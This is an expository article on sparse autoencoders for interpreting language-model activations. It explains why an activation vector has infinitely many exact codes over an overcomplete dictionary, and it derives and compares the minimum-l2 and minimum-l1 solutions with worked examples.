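# Non-uniqueness of sparse autoencoder decompositions: minimum-l2 and minimum-l1 solutions for one activation vector

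## How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation vector is a snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The autoencoder rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal parts compute its output, hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal terms or the names of presidents. Because the list has more directions than the vector has numbers, the same vector can be written as several different weighted sums, and researchers need a rule for choosing among them.

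### Activation vectors, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a list of n numbers called the activation vector, x. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, n is 768 in the residual stream. Elsewhere in a layer, each number is the output of a single neuron, which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

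Reading such a vector one neuron at a time sometimes works, but often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can infer very little about the input.

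The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store more features (roughly, properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

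In their toy experiment, a small network had to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a single number stores two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive value means that the first feature is on, and a negative value means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because the stored number is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is independently on one time in a hundred, both are on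 once in ten thousand inputs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One image-model neuron that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, and Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of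 Google DeepMind objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judges the work solid but in some ways overstated. If Cammarata is right, there is less need to look beyond neurons than most of the field has assumed. But the same arithmetic applies whenever a vector is described with more directions than dimensions.

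### Dictionary, code, encoder and decoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set, finding those directions from the vectors alone is the same problem as sparse dictionary learning, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and the vocabulary comes from it. The dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a direction of length 1. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than dimensions (m greater than n) and the atoms span the space. The code z is a list of m coefficients, one per atom, and Dz is the sum of the atoms weighted by those coefficients.

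The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes a code from the activation vector:

z = σ(Wx + b)

Each row of W detects one atom. The encoder takes the dot product of the row with x and adds an offset from b, which typically acts as a threshold. The activation function σ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder turns the code z back into a vector by computing Dz and adding a learned bias. This bias is the same for every input, so from here on x means the activation vector with the bias subtracted, and the reconstruction is Dz.

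For example, let x = (1, 1), and let the atoms be d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (1, 1)/√2, which are also the rows of W. The three detectors give 1, 1 and √2. Adding offsets of −1, −1 and 0 gives the code (0, 0, √2). The decoder multiplies d3 by √2, which recovers x.

Training adjusts W, b and D together over many activation vectors (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues) so that Dz comes close to x while z stays sparse, meaning mostly zeros. Training does not specify what any atom should mean, so people, or language models working for them, interpret each atom afterwards by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is large. Cunningham and colleagues found one atom that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation vector, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the atom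 helps the model write "let's".

They also scored many atoms for interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each atom from example texts, then used the description to predict the atom's coefficient on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. Atoms scored higher on average than the vector's own coordinates, random directions or principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared in the last one.

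With the dictionary in hand, one could search for a good code separately for each vector instead of training an encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the encoder for two reasons. It copes with very large datasets, and a search might be "too strong", finding features that the network itself cannot use. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), and the network certainly isn't doing that, whereas an encoder has about the same power as one of the network's own layers. This argument is sensible, but it leaves open how far the encoder's code falls short of the best one.

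### Measuring and enforcing sparsity

Three measures of a code come up constantly. Take the code z = (3, 0, −4, 0).

- The l0 norm is the number of nonzero coefficients, here 2.
- The l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, here 3 + 4 = 7.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(9 + 16) = 5.

Sparsity usually means a low l0 norm, which counts nonzero entries regardless of their size. If the 3 were 0.003, l0 would still be 2, while l1 and l2 would both fall to almost exactly 4. The l0 norm is also awkward for training, because training follows slopes and a count stays flat and then jumps. The original sparse autoencoders therefore used l1 as a proxy.

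In that design σ is the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. This alone doesn't make a code sparse enough, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, because small positive values survive it. So the quantity that training minimizes has a second term:

‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of coefficient. Suppose that x is t times a single atom, with t positive, and that only this atom is available. The loss is (t − z)² + λz, and its minimum lies at z = t − λ/2, or at zero if t is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true value of 0.05 becomes 0 and a true value of 1 becomes 0.9. The penalty removes small coefficients, as intended, but it also shrinks large ones, which is unwanted. The atoms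 need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could double the length of every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The other common design, the TopK autoencoder, has no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues let σ keep the k largest results and set the others to zero. Training then minimizes only the reconstruction error, and choosing k sets the l0 norm directly, without a search for a λ that gives the right count. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than ReLU with an l1 penalty did. A later variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every result below a learned threshold, with a separate threshold for each atom.

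All of these designs normally give coefficients that are zero or positive. ReLU can't output a negative number. With TopK, the k largest results are almost always positive, and Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to make sure. Such an autoencoder could therefore never produce the code (3, 0, −4, 0). Because it can't subtract an atom, the dictionary needs two atoms if a network uses both a direction and its opposite.

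### Sizes, and what people do with them

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* introduced a widely used set of dictionaries in early 2024. Each dictionary has 32 atoms for each of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 25,000 in all. On average, 12 to 71 atoms are active per token, depending on the layer, which is at most 0.3% of the dictionary. The reconstructions account for 99% of the variance of the activation vectors at the first layer and 91% to 98% at the others.

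Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues described a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Recent releases mostly fall in between. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million atoms and a target of 10 to 150 active atoms. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 atoms for activation vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, with a k of 50 or 100. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small, comparing dictionaries 4 to 16 times as wide as the model with about 32, 64 or 128 active atoms.

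In 2023 researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders to look inside models, but much of the current work uses the atoms for practical tasks. When a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team ranked the atoms by their coefficients and found a strongly active one associated with Chinese text. After the team suppressed that atom, the model answered in English. The same team uses codes to look for redundant questions in benchmarks, flag toxic text and guide further training. However, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team released its dictionaries in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it said it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account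 of what it does inside the model is wrong.

Bricken and colleagues raised that worry at the start, asking whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side. In the three-atom example, the encoder described x = (1, 1) with the code (0, 0, √2), which uses one atom, but the code (1, 1, 0), which uses the other two, gives exactly the same vector. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, note that there are typically many ways to write an activation vector as a combination of features, and that researchers resolve this by assuming the true combination is sparse. That is an assumption about the network, and the vector alone can't confirm it or determine which code describes the network.

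## Why one vector has infinitely many exact reconstructions

The codes (0, 0, √2) and (1, 1, 0) both reconstruct x = (1, 1), and so do infinitely many others. The condition Dz = x gives n equations, one for each number in x, but the code has m unknown coefficients. When m is greater than n, there are too few equations to determine the coefficients uniquely.

### The null-space argument

Take a dictionary D whose m atoms span a space of n dimensions, with m greater than n. Spanning means that every vector equals some weighted sum of the atoms, so x has at least one exact code. Call it z₀. The null space of D contains every list of coefficients v for which Dv = 0, meaning that the weighted atoms cancel out completely. Adding such a v to z₀ leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

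D(z₀ + v) = Dz₀ + Dv = x + 0 = x

Every exact code z differs from z₀ by a vector in the null space of D, because Dz = x implies D(z − z₀) = x − x = 0.

If the atoms span the space, the null space has dimension m − n. Some n of the atoms then span the space by themselves, and each of the other m − n atoms equals a weighted sum of those n. Subtracting that sum from the atom gives zero, so each leftover atom supplies one vector in the null space. These vectors are independent, because each uses a leftover atom that the others don't, and together they generate the whole null space. Since m is greater than n, the dimension is at least 1 and the null space contains infinitely many vectors. The GPT-2 small dictionaries with 32 atoms per dimension have m = 24,576 and n = 768. If their atoms span the space, a code can change in 23,808 independent directions while the vector stays the same.

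Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) point out in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* that knowing both x and the true overcomplete dictionary is not enough to solve for a unique code.

In the two-dimensional example, the atoms are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (1, 1)/√2. A vector v = (v1, v2, v3) is in the null space when v1 + v3/√2 = 0 and v2 + v3/√2 = 0. The solutions are the multiples of (1, 1, −√2), so the null space is a line, as it should be with m − n = 3 − 2 = 1. Adding t times this vector to the code (0, 0, √2) gives every exact code for x = (1, 1):

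z = (t, t, √2(1 − t))

| t | Code | How it builds (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, √2) | d3 alone |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, √2/2) | half from d1 and d2, half from d3 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | d1 and d2 |
| 2 | (2, 2, −√2) | too much of d1 and d2, with d3 subtracted |

The code at t = 0 is the minimum-l1 solution and the code at t = 1/2 is the minimum-l2 solution, but the equation Dz = x does not determine which to choose.

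### When coefficients can't be negative

A standard sparse autoencoder cannot produce the code at t = 2, because its coefficients are always zero or positive. This restriction reduces the line of solutions for x = (1, 1) to the segment with t between 0 and 1, which still contains infinitely many codes.

For x = (1, 0), the restriction leaves only one of the exact codes (1 + t, t, −√2t). The second coefficient requires t ≥ 0 and the third requires t ≤ 0, so t = 0 and the code is (1, 0, 0). The vector x = (−1, 0) has no nonnegative code, because no sum of these three atoms with nonnegative weights has a negative first coordinate.

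A vector x has either zero, one or infinitely many nonnegative codes that reconstruct it exactly. If two different nonnegative codes reconstruct x, then so does every weighted average of them, and these averages are also nonnegative.

A nonnegative exact code z is one of infinitely many exactly when the null space contains a nonzero vector v with no negative entry in any position where z is zero. This is because a zero coefficient can only increase, while a positive one can change slightly in either direction. For the code (0, 0, √2), the vector v = (1, 1, −√2) meets the condition, since its only negative entry is where the code is positive. The code (1, 0, 0) fails the condition because its last two coefficients are zero, and the last two entries of every nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −√2) have opposite signs.

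This condition concerns one vector at a time. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) prove a condition on the whole dictionary in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*. A vector can have a unique nonnegative code only if all the atoms lie strictly on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If there is no such hyperplane, some atoms cancel when added with positive weights, so any positive multiple of that combination can be added to a code without changing the reconstruction. For instance, if we add a fourth atom d4 = (−1, 0) to the example, then d1 + d4 = 0, and the vector (1, 0) has the code (1 + γ, 0, 0, γ) for every γ ≥ 0.

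The three original atoms pass the test because they all point up, right or both. Large dictionaries probably don't. Wang and colleagues quote a formula for the probability that no vector has a unique nonnegative code when m atoms point in random directions in n dimensions. It equals the chance of getting at least n heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For three atoms in a plane, this is the chance of two heads in two tosses, or 1/4. For 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, it is the chance of at least 768 heads in 24,575 tosses, which is practically 1.

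Trained atoms aren't random, but they probably don't all lie on one side of a hyperplane either. If they did, all the reconstructions would lie on that side too. The bias that the autoencoder subtracts usually starts near the center of the data. If it stays there, activation vectors fall on both sides of any such hyperplane, and the autoencoder would do badly on half of them. We would therefore expect a reasonable dictionary to have atoms on both sides of every hyperplane, and someone could check this directly on the released ones. If it holds, every vector with a nonnegative exact code has infinitely many such codes.

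### Exact codes are rarely sparse

Few, if any, of the infinitely many exact codes for a vector are sparse. Any k atoms can produce only vectors in a subspace of at most k dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, codes with one active atom can produce only vectors on three lines, one for each atom. The vector (1, 1) lies on the line through d3, but a point picked at random from the plane almost certainly misses all three lines, because lines have no area.

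The same holds for any k below n. There are about 10^155 ways to choose 50 atoms out of 24,576, but each choice spans a subspace with zero volume in 768 dimensions, and a finite union of such subspaces also has zero volume (measure zero). A generic activation vector, meaning one with no special relation to the dictionary, therefore has no exact code with 50 active atoms and normally needs 768.

Whether real activation vectors are generic in this sense is an empirical question. If a network built each vector from 50 atoms of D, every vector would lie in one of the special subspaces and the volume argument would not apply. So far, trained autoencoders don't come close to reconstructing activations exactly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active atoms on the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In the middle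 layers, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, which inflates the usual accuracy figures. The autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found errors of a similar size. They used 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active, for vectors of 768 numbers from Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1. A TopK autoencoder left an average squared error of 0.166. This error doesn't prove that no exact sparse code exists, because the autoencoder may fail to find one. They also generated artificial vectors as sums of 40 atoms from a known dictionary, so each vector had an exact sparse code. A TopK autoencoder trained on these vectors left an error of 0.447, whereas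 a modified design, which allows negative coefficients and refines its code over five steps, reduced the error to 0.001.

### What tolerance for error adds

In practice, researchers accept any code for which the length of x − Dz stays below some tolerance. This makes sparse codes possible again, but it also allows more of them. If a code's error is strictly below the tolerance, all its active coefficients can shift slightly without exceeding it. Zero coefficients can also become nonzero. Nelson and colleagues note that dictionaries trained with ReLU or TopK often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, and adding a little of both atoms in a pair barely changes the reconstruction.

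If some error is tolerated, two codes can both be acceptable even when they have no atom in common. For example, a vector of length 1 that points halfway between d1 and d3 is at 22.5 degrees to each, and its exact codes need at least two atoms. Using d1 alone, with a coefficient of 0.92, leaves a squared error of 0.146, and using d3 alone leaves the same error. Both errors are below the 0.166 that the TopK autoencoder left on Pythia-160M, so both one-atom codes would pass by that standard. A plane with three atoms is a poor model of a space with 768 dimensions, but it gives a sense of how much freedom an error of that size allows.

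Requiring the smallest error for a given number of atoms breaks the tie as soon as the vector is slightly closer to d1 or d3. The choice of atom then depends on a difference in error far smaller than the error itself.

### Equal sparsity does not settle the choice

Suppose that a code has to be exact and also has to use as few atoms as possible. For x = (1, 1), this picks out (0, 0, √2). For x = (2, 1), it fails. No single atom points in that direction, so the minimum is two atoms, and two nonnegative codes achieve it:

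- (2, 1, 0), which is 2d1 + d2
- (1, 0, √2), which is d1 + √2d3

If negative coefficients are allowed, (0, −1, 2√2) is a third exact code. The l0 count takes only whole-number values and is 2 for all three codes, so it can't distinguish them. Their l1 norms differ, with 3 for (2, 1, 0) and about 2.41 for (1, 0, √2).

Ties are unavoidable here because the codes use as many atoms as there are dimensions, and any two of these atoms can build any vector in the plane. They are less likely when codes use 50 atoms in 768 dimensions. Subtracting one exact 50-atom code from another gives a vector in the dictionary's null space with at most 100 nonzero entries. So a tie requires a linearly dependent set of at most 100 atoms, meaning that some weighted combination of them cancels. Randomly directed atoms in 768 dimensions contain no such set, since it takes 769 of them to cancel. An exact code with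 k atoms is unique when the dictionary has no dependent set of 2k atoms or fewer. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) takes this condition from classical dictionary learning.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the condition can fail at any sparsity level k from 2 up to the number of dimensions. Their dictionary contains k perpendicular atoms and two different mixtures of the last two. A code can use either the original pair or the two mixtures and produce the same reconstruction. Two autoencoders with the same dictionary could therefore activate different atoms for the same vector. The proof allows negative coefficients, and without them the swap works only for some vectors. The dictionary is also artificial, with every atom confined to the same k dimensions. The proof shows that the dictionary alone doesn't determine the codes, which specialists in sparse coding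 already knew, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries behave this way.

There is better evidence that ties matter in training. Delisle and Tan studied how autoencoders represent the dominant direction in a network's activation vectors. An autoencoder can use one atom pointing along that direction, or several atoms that lean away from it on different sides, because their sideways parts cancel, just as d1 + d2 equals √2d3. TopK doesn't penalize large coefficients, so it doesn't favor either option when both fit within k. When they trained the same autoencoder on GPT-2 from different random starting points, only 6.4% of the 50 atoms that mattered most to the model's predictions had a close match in another run.

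They then added an l1 penalty to the TopK loss. Leaning atoms need larger coefficients to produce the same reconstruction (a total of 2 rather than √2 in the two-dimensional example), so the penalty favors atoms closer to the dominant direction. The share of top atoms with a match rose to 94.9%, while the average number of active atoms fell only from 64 to 63.5 and the error hardly changed. The penalty therefore selected among dictionaries that were about equally sparse and accurate. But each run learned its own dictionary, so the experiment doesn't measure how many alternative codes a single dictionary allows for one vector.

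### Different codes, different explanations

Ties between codes matter more when the codes lead to different descriptions of the vector, and *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a 2024 post, argues that they can. Researchers usually explain an activation vector by combining the verbal labels of the atoms active in its code. This gives one explanation per vector only if each vector has one code, or if all its codes lead to roughly the same description.

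The post's counterexample needs three atoms, with the third built from the other two:

f3 = f2 − αf1

Here α is any number greater than −1. The vector f1 + f2 has the code (1, 1, 0). It also has the code (1 + α, 0, 1), because (1 + α)f1 + (f2 − αf1) = f1 + f2. Both codes are exact, use two atoms and have no negative coefficients. The tie at x = (2, 1) is an example with f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (1, 1) and α = 1, if we set aside the rule that atoms have length 1. Then f3 = (0, 1), and the two codes give f1 + f2 and 2f1 + f3.

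Because α can be arbitrarily large, the two codes can be arbitrarily far apart, and the post concludes that even slightly imperfect labels could yield wildly different explanations. The algebra is right, but when α is large, the alternative code is odd because its two terms mostly cancel. Suppose f1 and f2 are perpendicular and α = 3. Once f3 is scaled to length 1, it points almost directly away from f1, with a cosine similarity of −0.95. The alternative code then uses 4 units of f1 and about 3.2 of f3. Its l1 norm is about 7.2, compared with 2 for the simple code.

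An l1 tie-breaker would therefore rule out the extreme cases. The post argues that there is no principled reason to prefer l1 to l2, since the official criteria are reconstruction error and l0. This objection is fair for TopK but less convincing for autoencoders trained with an l1 penalty, which favors small coefficients whatever the designer's reason for including it. The post also does not treat the encoder's own output as the correct code, because a different encoder could fit the same dictionary equally well. It instead proposes description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write the code down.

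The post gives a practical example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. It uses features 2861, 12998 and 16146 from the layer 16 dictionary of about 16,000 atoms as f1, f2 and f3, and reports that f3 is approximately f2 − αf1 with α = 0.01. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automatically written feature descriptions, the labels for f1 and f2 are purely about symbols, but replacing f2 with f3 gives an explanation about expressing inability in language. The author found this example in a few minutes on a laptop and expects worse ones in larger dictionaries and at higher values of k.

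The small value of α makes this example much weaker. With α = 0.01, the two codes are (1, 1, 0) and (1.01, 0, 1), so f3 replaces f2 and the amount of f1 hardly changes. If the relation were exact, f2 and f3 would point in directions less than 0.6 degrees apart. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) illustrates a highly coherent dictionary with two identical atoms, either of which can replace the other, and this case would be very close to that. However, the relation is only approximate, and the post doesn't give the size of the error. If the error is well above 0.01, it is much larger than the contribution of f1, and there is no evidence that f1 is related to the difference between f2 and f3.

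So the example may show that near-duplicate atoms can receive inconsistent labels, rather than that one vector has two substantially different decompositions. Inconsistent labels are still a problem for anyone who reads them as the meaning of a direction, but both labels could be accurate. A label depends on the texts where its atom is active, which the encoder determines, and two atoms with almost the same direction in the dictionary can have different rows in the encoder. One could be active on strings of symbols and the other on phrases such as "unable to". A more persuasive example would have α close to 1 and an approximation error much smaller than the f1 term. The post describes the likely practical consequences for people who use sparse autoencoders as "probably nothing dramatic".

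## The minimum-l2 and minimum-l1 solutions compared

Choosing the exact code with the smallest norm almost always picks out a single code, but which code it picks depends heavily on the norm. The minimum-l2 solution spreads a vector over practically the whole dictionary, while the minimum-l1 solution needs at most n atoms, however many the dictionary contains. Both results hold for any vector, whether it comes from a language model or is random.

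### Deriving the minimum-l2 solution

The problem is to minimize ½‖z‖₂² subject to Dz = x. (Squaring the norm doesn't change which code is smallest, and the ½ only tidies the derivative.) The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches an unknown number to each constraint and then treats the problem as unconstrained. The equation Dz = x contains n constraints, so the multipliers form a list y of n numbers:

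L(z, y) = ½zᵀz − yᵀ(Dz − x)

The superscript ᵀ means transpose, so yᵀ(Dz − x) is a dot product. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to z is zero, which gives z − Dᵀy = 0, or z = Dᵀy. Each coefficient is therefore the dot product of its atom with the same vector y. Substituting this into Dz = x gives DDᵀy = x. The n-by-n matrix DDᵀ has an inverse because the atoms span the space, so y = (DDᵀ)⁻¹x and

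z = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x

In the two-dimensional example, DDᵀ has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off the diagonal. For x = (1, 1), this gives y = (0.5, 0.5). The dot products of y with d1, d2 and d3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707. These are the entries of the code at t = 1/2 on the line of exact codes.

This solution has no component in the null space of D. If Dv = 0, then vᵀz = vᵀDᵀy = (Dv)ᵀy = 0, so z is perpendicular to v. Every other exact code has the form z + v, and by Pythagoras its squared norm is ‖z‖₂² + ‖v‖₂², which is larger unless v is zero. The minimum-l2 solution is therefore unique for every dictionary and every x. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad attribute this uniqueness to strict convexity in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (2009). The squared l2 norm curves upward in every direction, so it can't have two lowest points on a flat set of solutions.

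The factor (DDᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between atoms. Without it, the coefficients would be the plain dot products Dᵀx. For x = (1, 1) these are 1, 1 and 1.414, and the weighted atoms add up to (2, 2), which is twice x. For x = (1, 0) the weighted atoms add up to (1.5, 0.5), which points in a different direction from x. Using the dot products this way confuses analysis, which measures how well each atom matches a signal, with synthesis, which finds coefficients that rebuild it. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) warn against this confusion in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*.

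### Why the minimum-l2 code is dense

A coefficient in the minimum-l2 code is zero only when its atom is exactly perpendicular to y. For each atom, the vectors x for which this happens form a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, which has no volume. A generic x therefore gives every atom a nonzero coefficient, and many of these are negative. Replacing x with −x reverses every sign, so over a set of vectors symmetric about the origin, each coefficient is negative half the time.

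Even a vector that equals a single atom gets a dense minimum-l2 code. For x = (1, 0), which is d1, the formula gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.354). The d1 term supplies only three quarters of x, the d3 term supplies the rest, and the negative d2 term cancels the upward part that d3 adds. Chen and colleagues found the same thing at a larger scale. When they built a signal from one atom of a wavelet packet dictionary, a standard overcomplete dictionary in signal processing, the minimum-l2 solution spread it over many atoms. When they combined six atoms, the solution used every atom that overlapped with any of the six.

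The formula has the advantage of being linear in x. The code for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their codes, and the same matrix works for every vector. For example, the codes for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are (0.75, −0.25, 0.354) and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.354), which add up to the code for (1, 1).

### Tight frames

The formula becomes simpler when the atoms cover all directions evenly. Mathematicians call a set of vectors that spans a finite-dimensional space a frame, and a frame is tight when DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, say cI. The constant c follows from adding up the diagonal of DDᵀ. The sum is nc, but it also equals the sum of the squared lengths of the atoms, which is m because every atom has length 1. So c = m/n, and

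z = (n/m)Dᵀx

The coefficient of each atom is then its dot product with x, multiplied by n/m. The ratio m/n measures how redundant the dictionary is, as in *A quantitative notion of redundancy for finite frames* (2009). In a tight dictionary with 32 atoms per dimension, each coefficient is the dot product divided by 32.

For any dictionary, the minimum-l2 solution has coefficient energy xᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x, which equals (n/m)‖x‖₂² for a tight frame. A code can therefore have far less energy than the vector it reconstructs. For example, a dictionary made of 32 copies of each of n perpendicular atoms is a tight frame. The minimum-l2 solution gives each copy 1/32 of the coefficient that a single atom would need. The 32 coefficients add up to that single coefficient, but their squares add up to only 1/32 of its square.

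The three-atom dictionary isn't tight, because it covers the direction of (1, 1) more heavily than the direction of (1, −1). Both vectors have squared length 2, but their minimum-l2 codes have energies of 1 and 2, respectively. Trained dictionaries probably aren't tight either, since training puts atoms where the data are, so the n/m formula is only a guide for them.

### Adding a nonnegativity constraint

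Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative coefficients. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes this to a common intuition that each atom should only add to the representation. If we keep the l2 norm but require z ≥ 0, the condition z = Dᵀy changes to

z = ReLU(Dᵀy)

where y has to make DReLU(Dᵀy) equal to x. An atom whose dot product with y is negative now gets a coefficient of exactly zero. For x = (1, 1) nothing changes, because the original code was already nonnegative. For x = (1, 0), the code becomes (1, 0, 0), the only nonnegative exact code.

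The solution remains unique when it exists, but it is no longer linear in x. It somewhat resembles an encoder's output, but an encoder computes its dot products from x with fixed weights, whereas finding y requires solving an equation for each x. The constraint doesn't produce a sparse code in general. In a large dictionary of randomly directed atoms, y has a positive dot product with about half of them, so the density falls from 100% to about 50%.

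### The minimum-l1 solution as a linear program

Replacing the l2 norm with the l1 norm gives a problem that Chen and colleagues named basis pursuit:

minimize ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x

There is no formula for the answer comparable to the pseudoinverse, because the absolute value has a kink at zero and calculus breaks down at exactly the codes of interest. However, the problem can take the form of a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The trick is to split each coefficient into a positive part p and a negative part q, so that z = p − q:

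minimize Σ(pᵢ + qᵢ) subject to D(p − q) = x, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0

At the minimum, pᵢ and qᵢ are never both positive, because subtracting the smaller from both would leave z unchanged and reduce the sum. The sum therefore equals the l1 norm of z. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, q is unnecessary and the problem is to minimize the sum of the coefficients.

The main practical reason to prefer l1 to l0 is that the l1 problem can be written as a linear program, and fast methods for solving those have existed for decades. Bruckstein and colleagues place the l1 problem between the l2 and l0 problems because it is convex, like the l2 problem, and is in some sense the convex problem closest to counting nonzeros. The l1 solution is not always the sparsest code. It also differs from the code that an autoencoder with an l1 penalty is trained to produce, because the penalty trades the norm against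 reconstruction error and shrinks the coefficients.

The minimum-l1 solution takes much more computation than the minimum-l2 solution. Chen and colleagues report a linear program with 8,192 equations and 212,992 unknowns, which they could solve only because of then-recent advances in linear programming. They started from the minimum-l2 solution and improved it step by step. For a GPT-2 small dictionary with 24,576 atoms, the program would have 768 equations and 49,152 unknowns. That is manageable, but we would have to solve a new program for every token, whereas for the minimum-l2 solution we compute one matrix and reuse it.

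### Why the l1 norm favors zeros

The two norms differ in how much they penalize small coefficients. Raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the l1 norm but only 0.0001 to the squared l2 norm, so the minimum-l2 solution tends to use a little of every atom. The l1 penalty grows at the same rate from zero onward, so an atom stays at zero in the minimum-l1 solution unless using it reduces the total size of the other coefficients by at least as much as it adds.

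The exact codes for x = (1, 1) are (t, t, √2(1 − t)), and only d3 is active at t = 0. Increasing t slightly from 0 adds 2t to the l1 norm through the coefficients of d1 and d2 but removes only 1.414t through the coefficient of d3, so the l1 norm rises. The same change adds 2t² to the squared l2 norm through d1 and d2 and removes about 4t through d3. For small t the reduction is much larger than the increase, and the squared l2 norm keeps falling until t reaches 1/2.

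Textbooks usually explain this with a picture. With three atoms, the codes with a given l2 norm form a sphere, and those with a given l1 norm form an octahedron with its six corners on the coordinate axes. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) describes inflating the shape from the origin until it first touches the line of exact codes. The point of contact is the exact code with the smallest norm. A sphere has no corners or edges, so contact normally happens where every coefficient is nonzero. The octahedron sticks out at its corners, where two coefficients are zero, and along its edges, where one is zero. Because of this "pointiness", as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls it, the line normally touches the octahedron at a corner or an edge.

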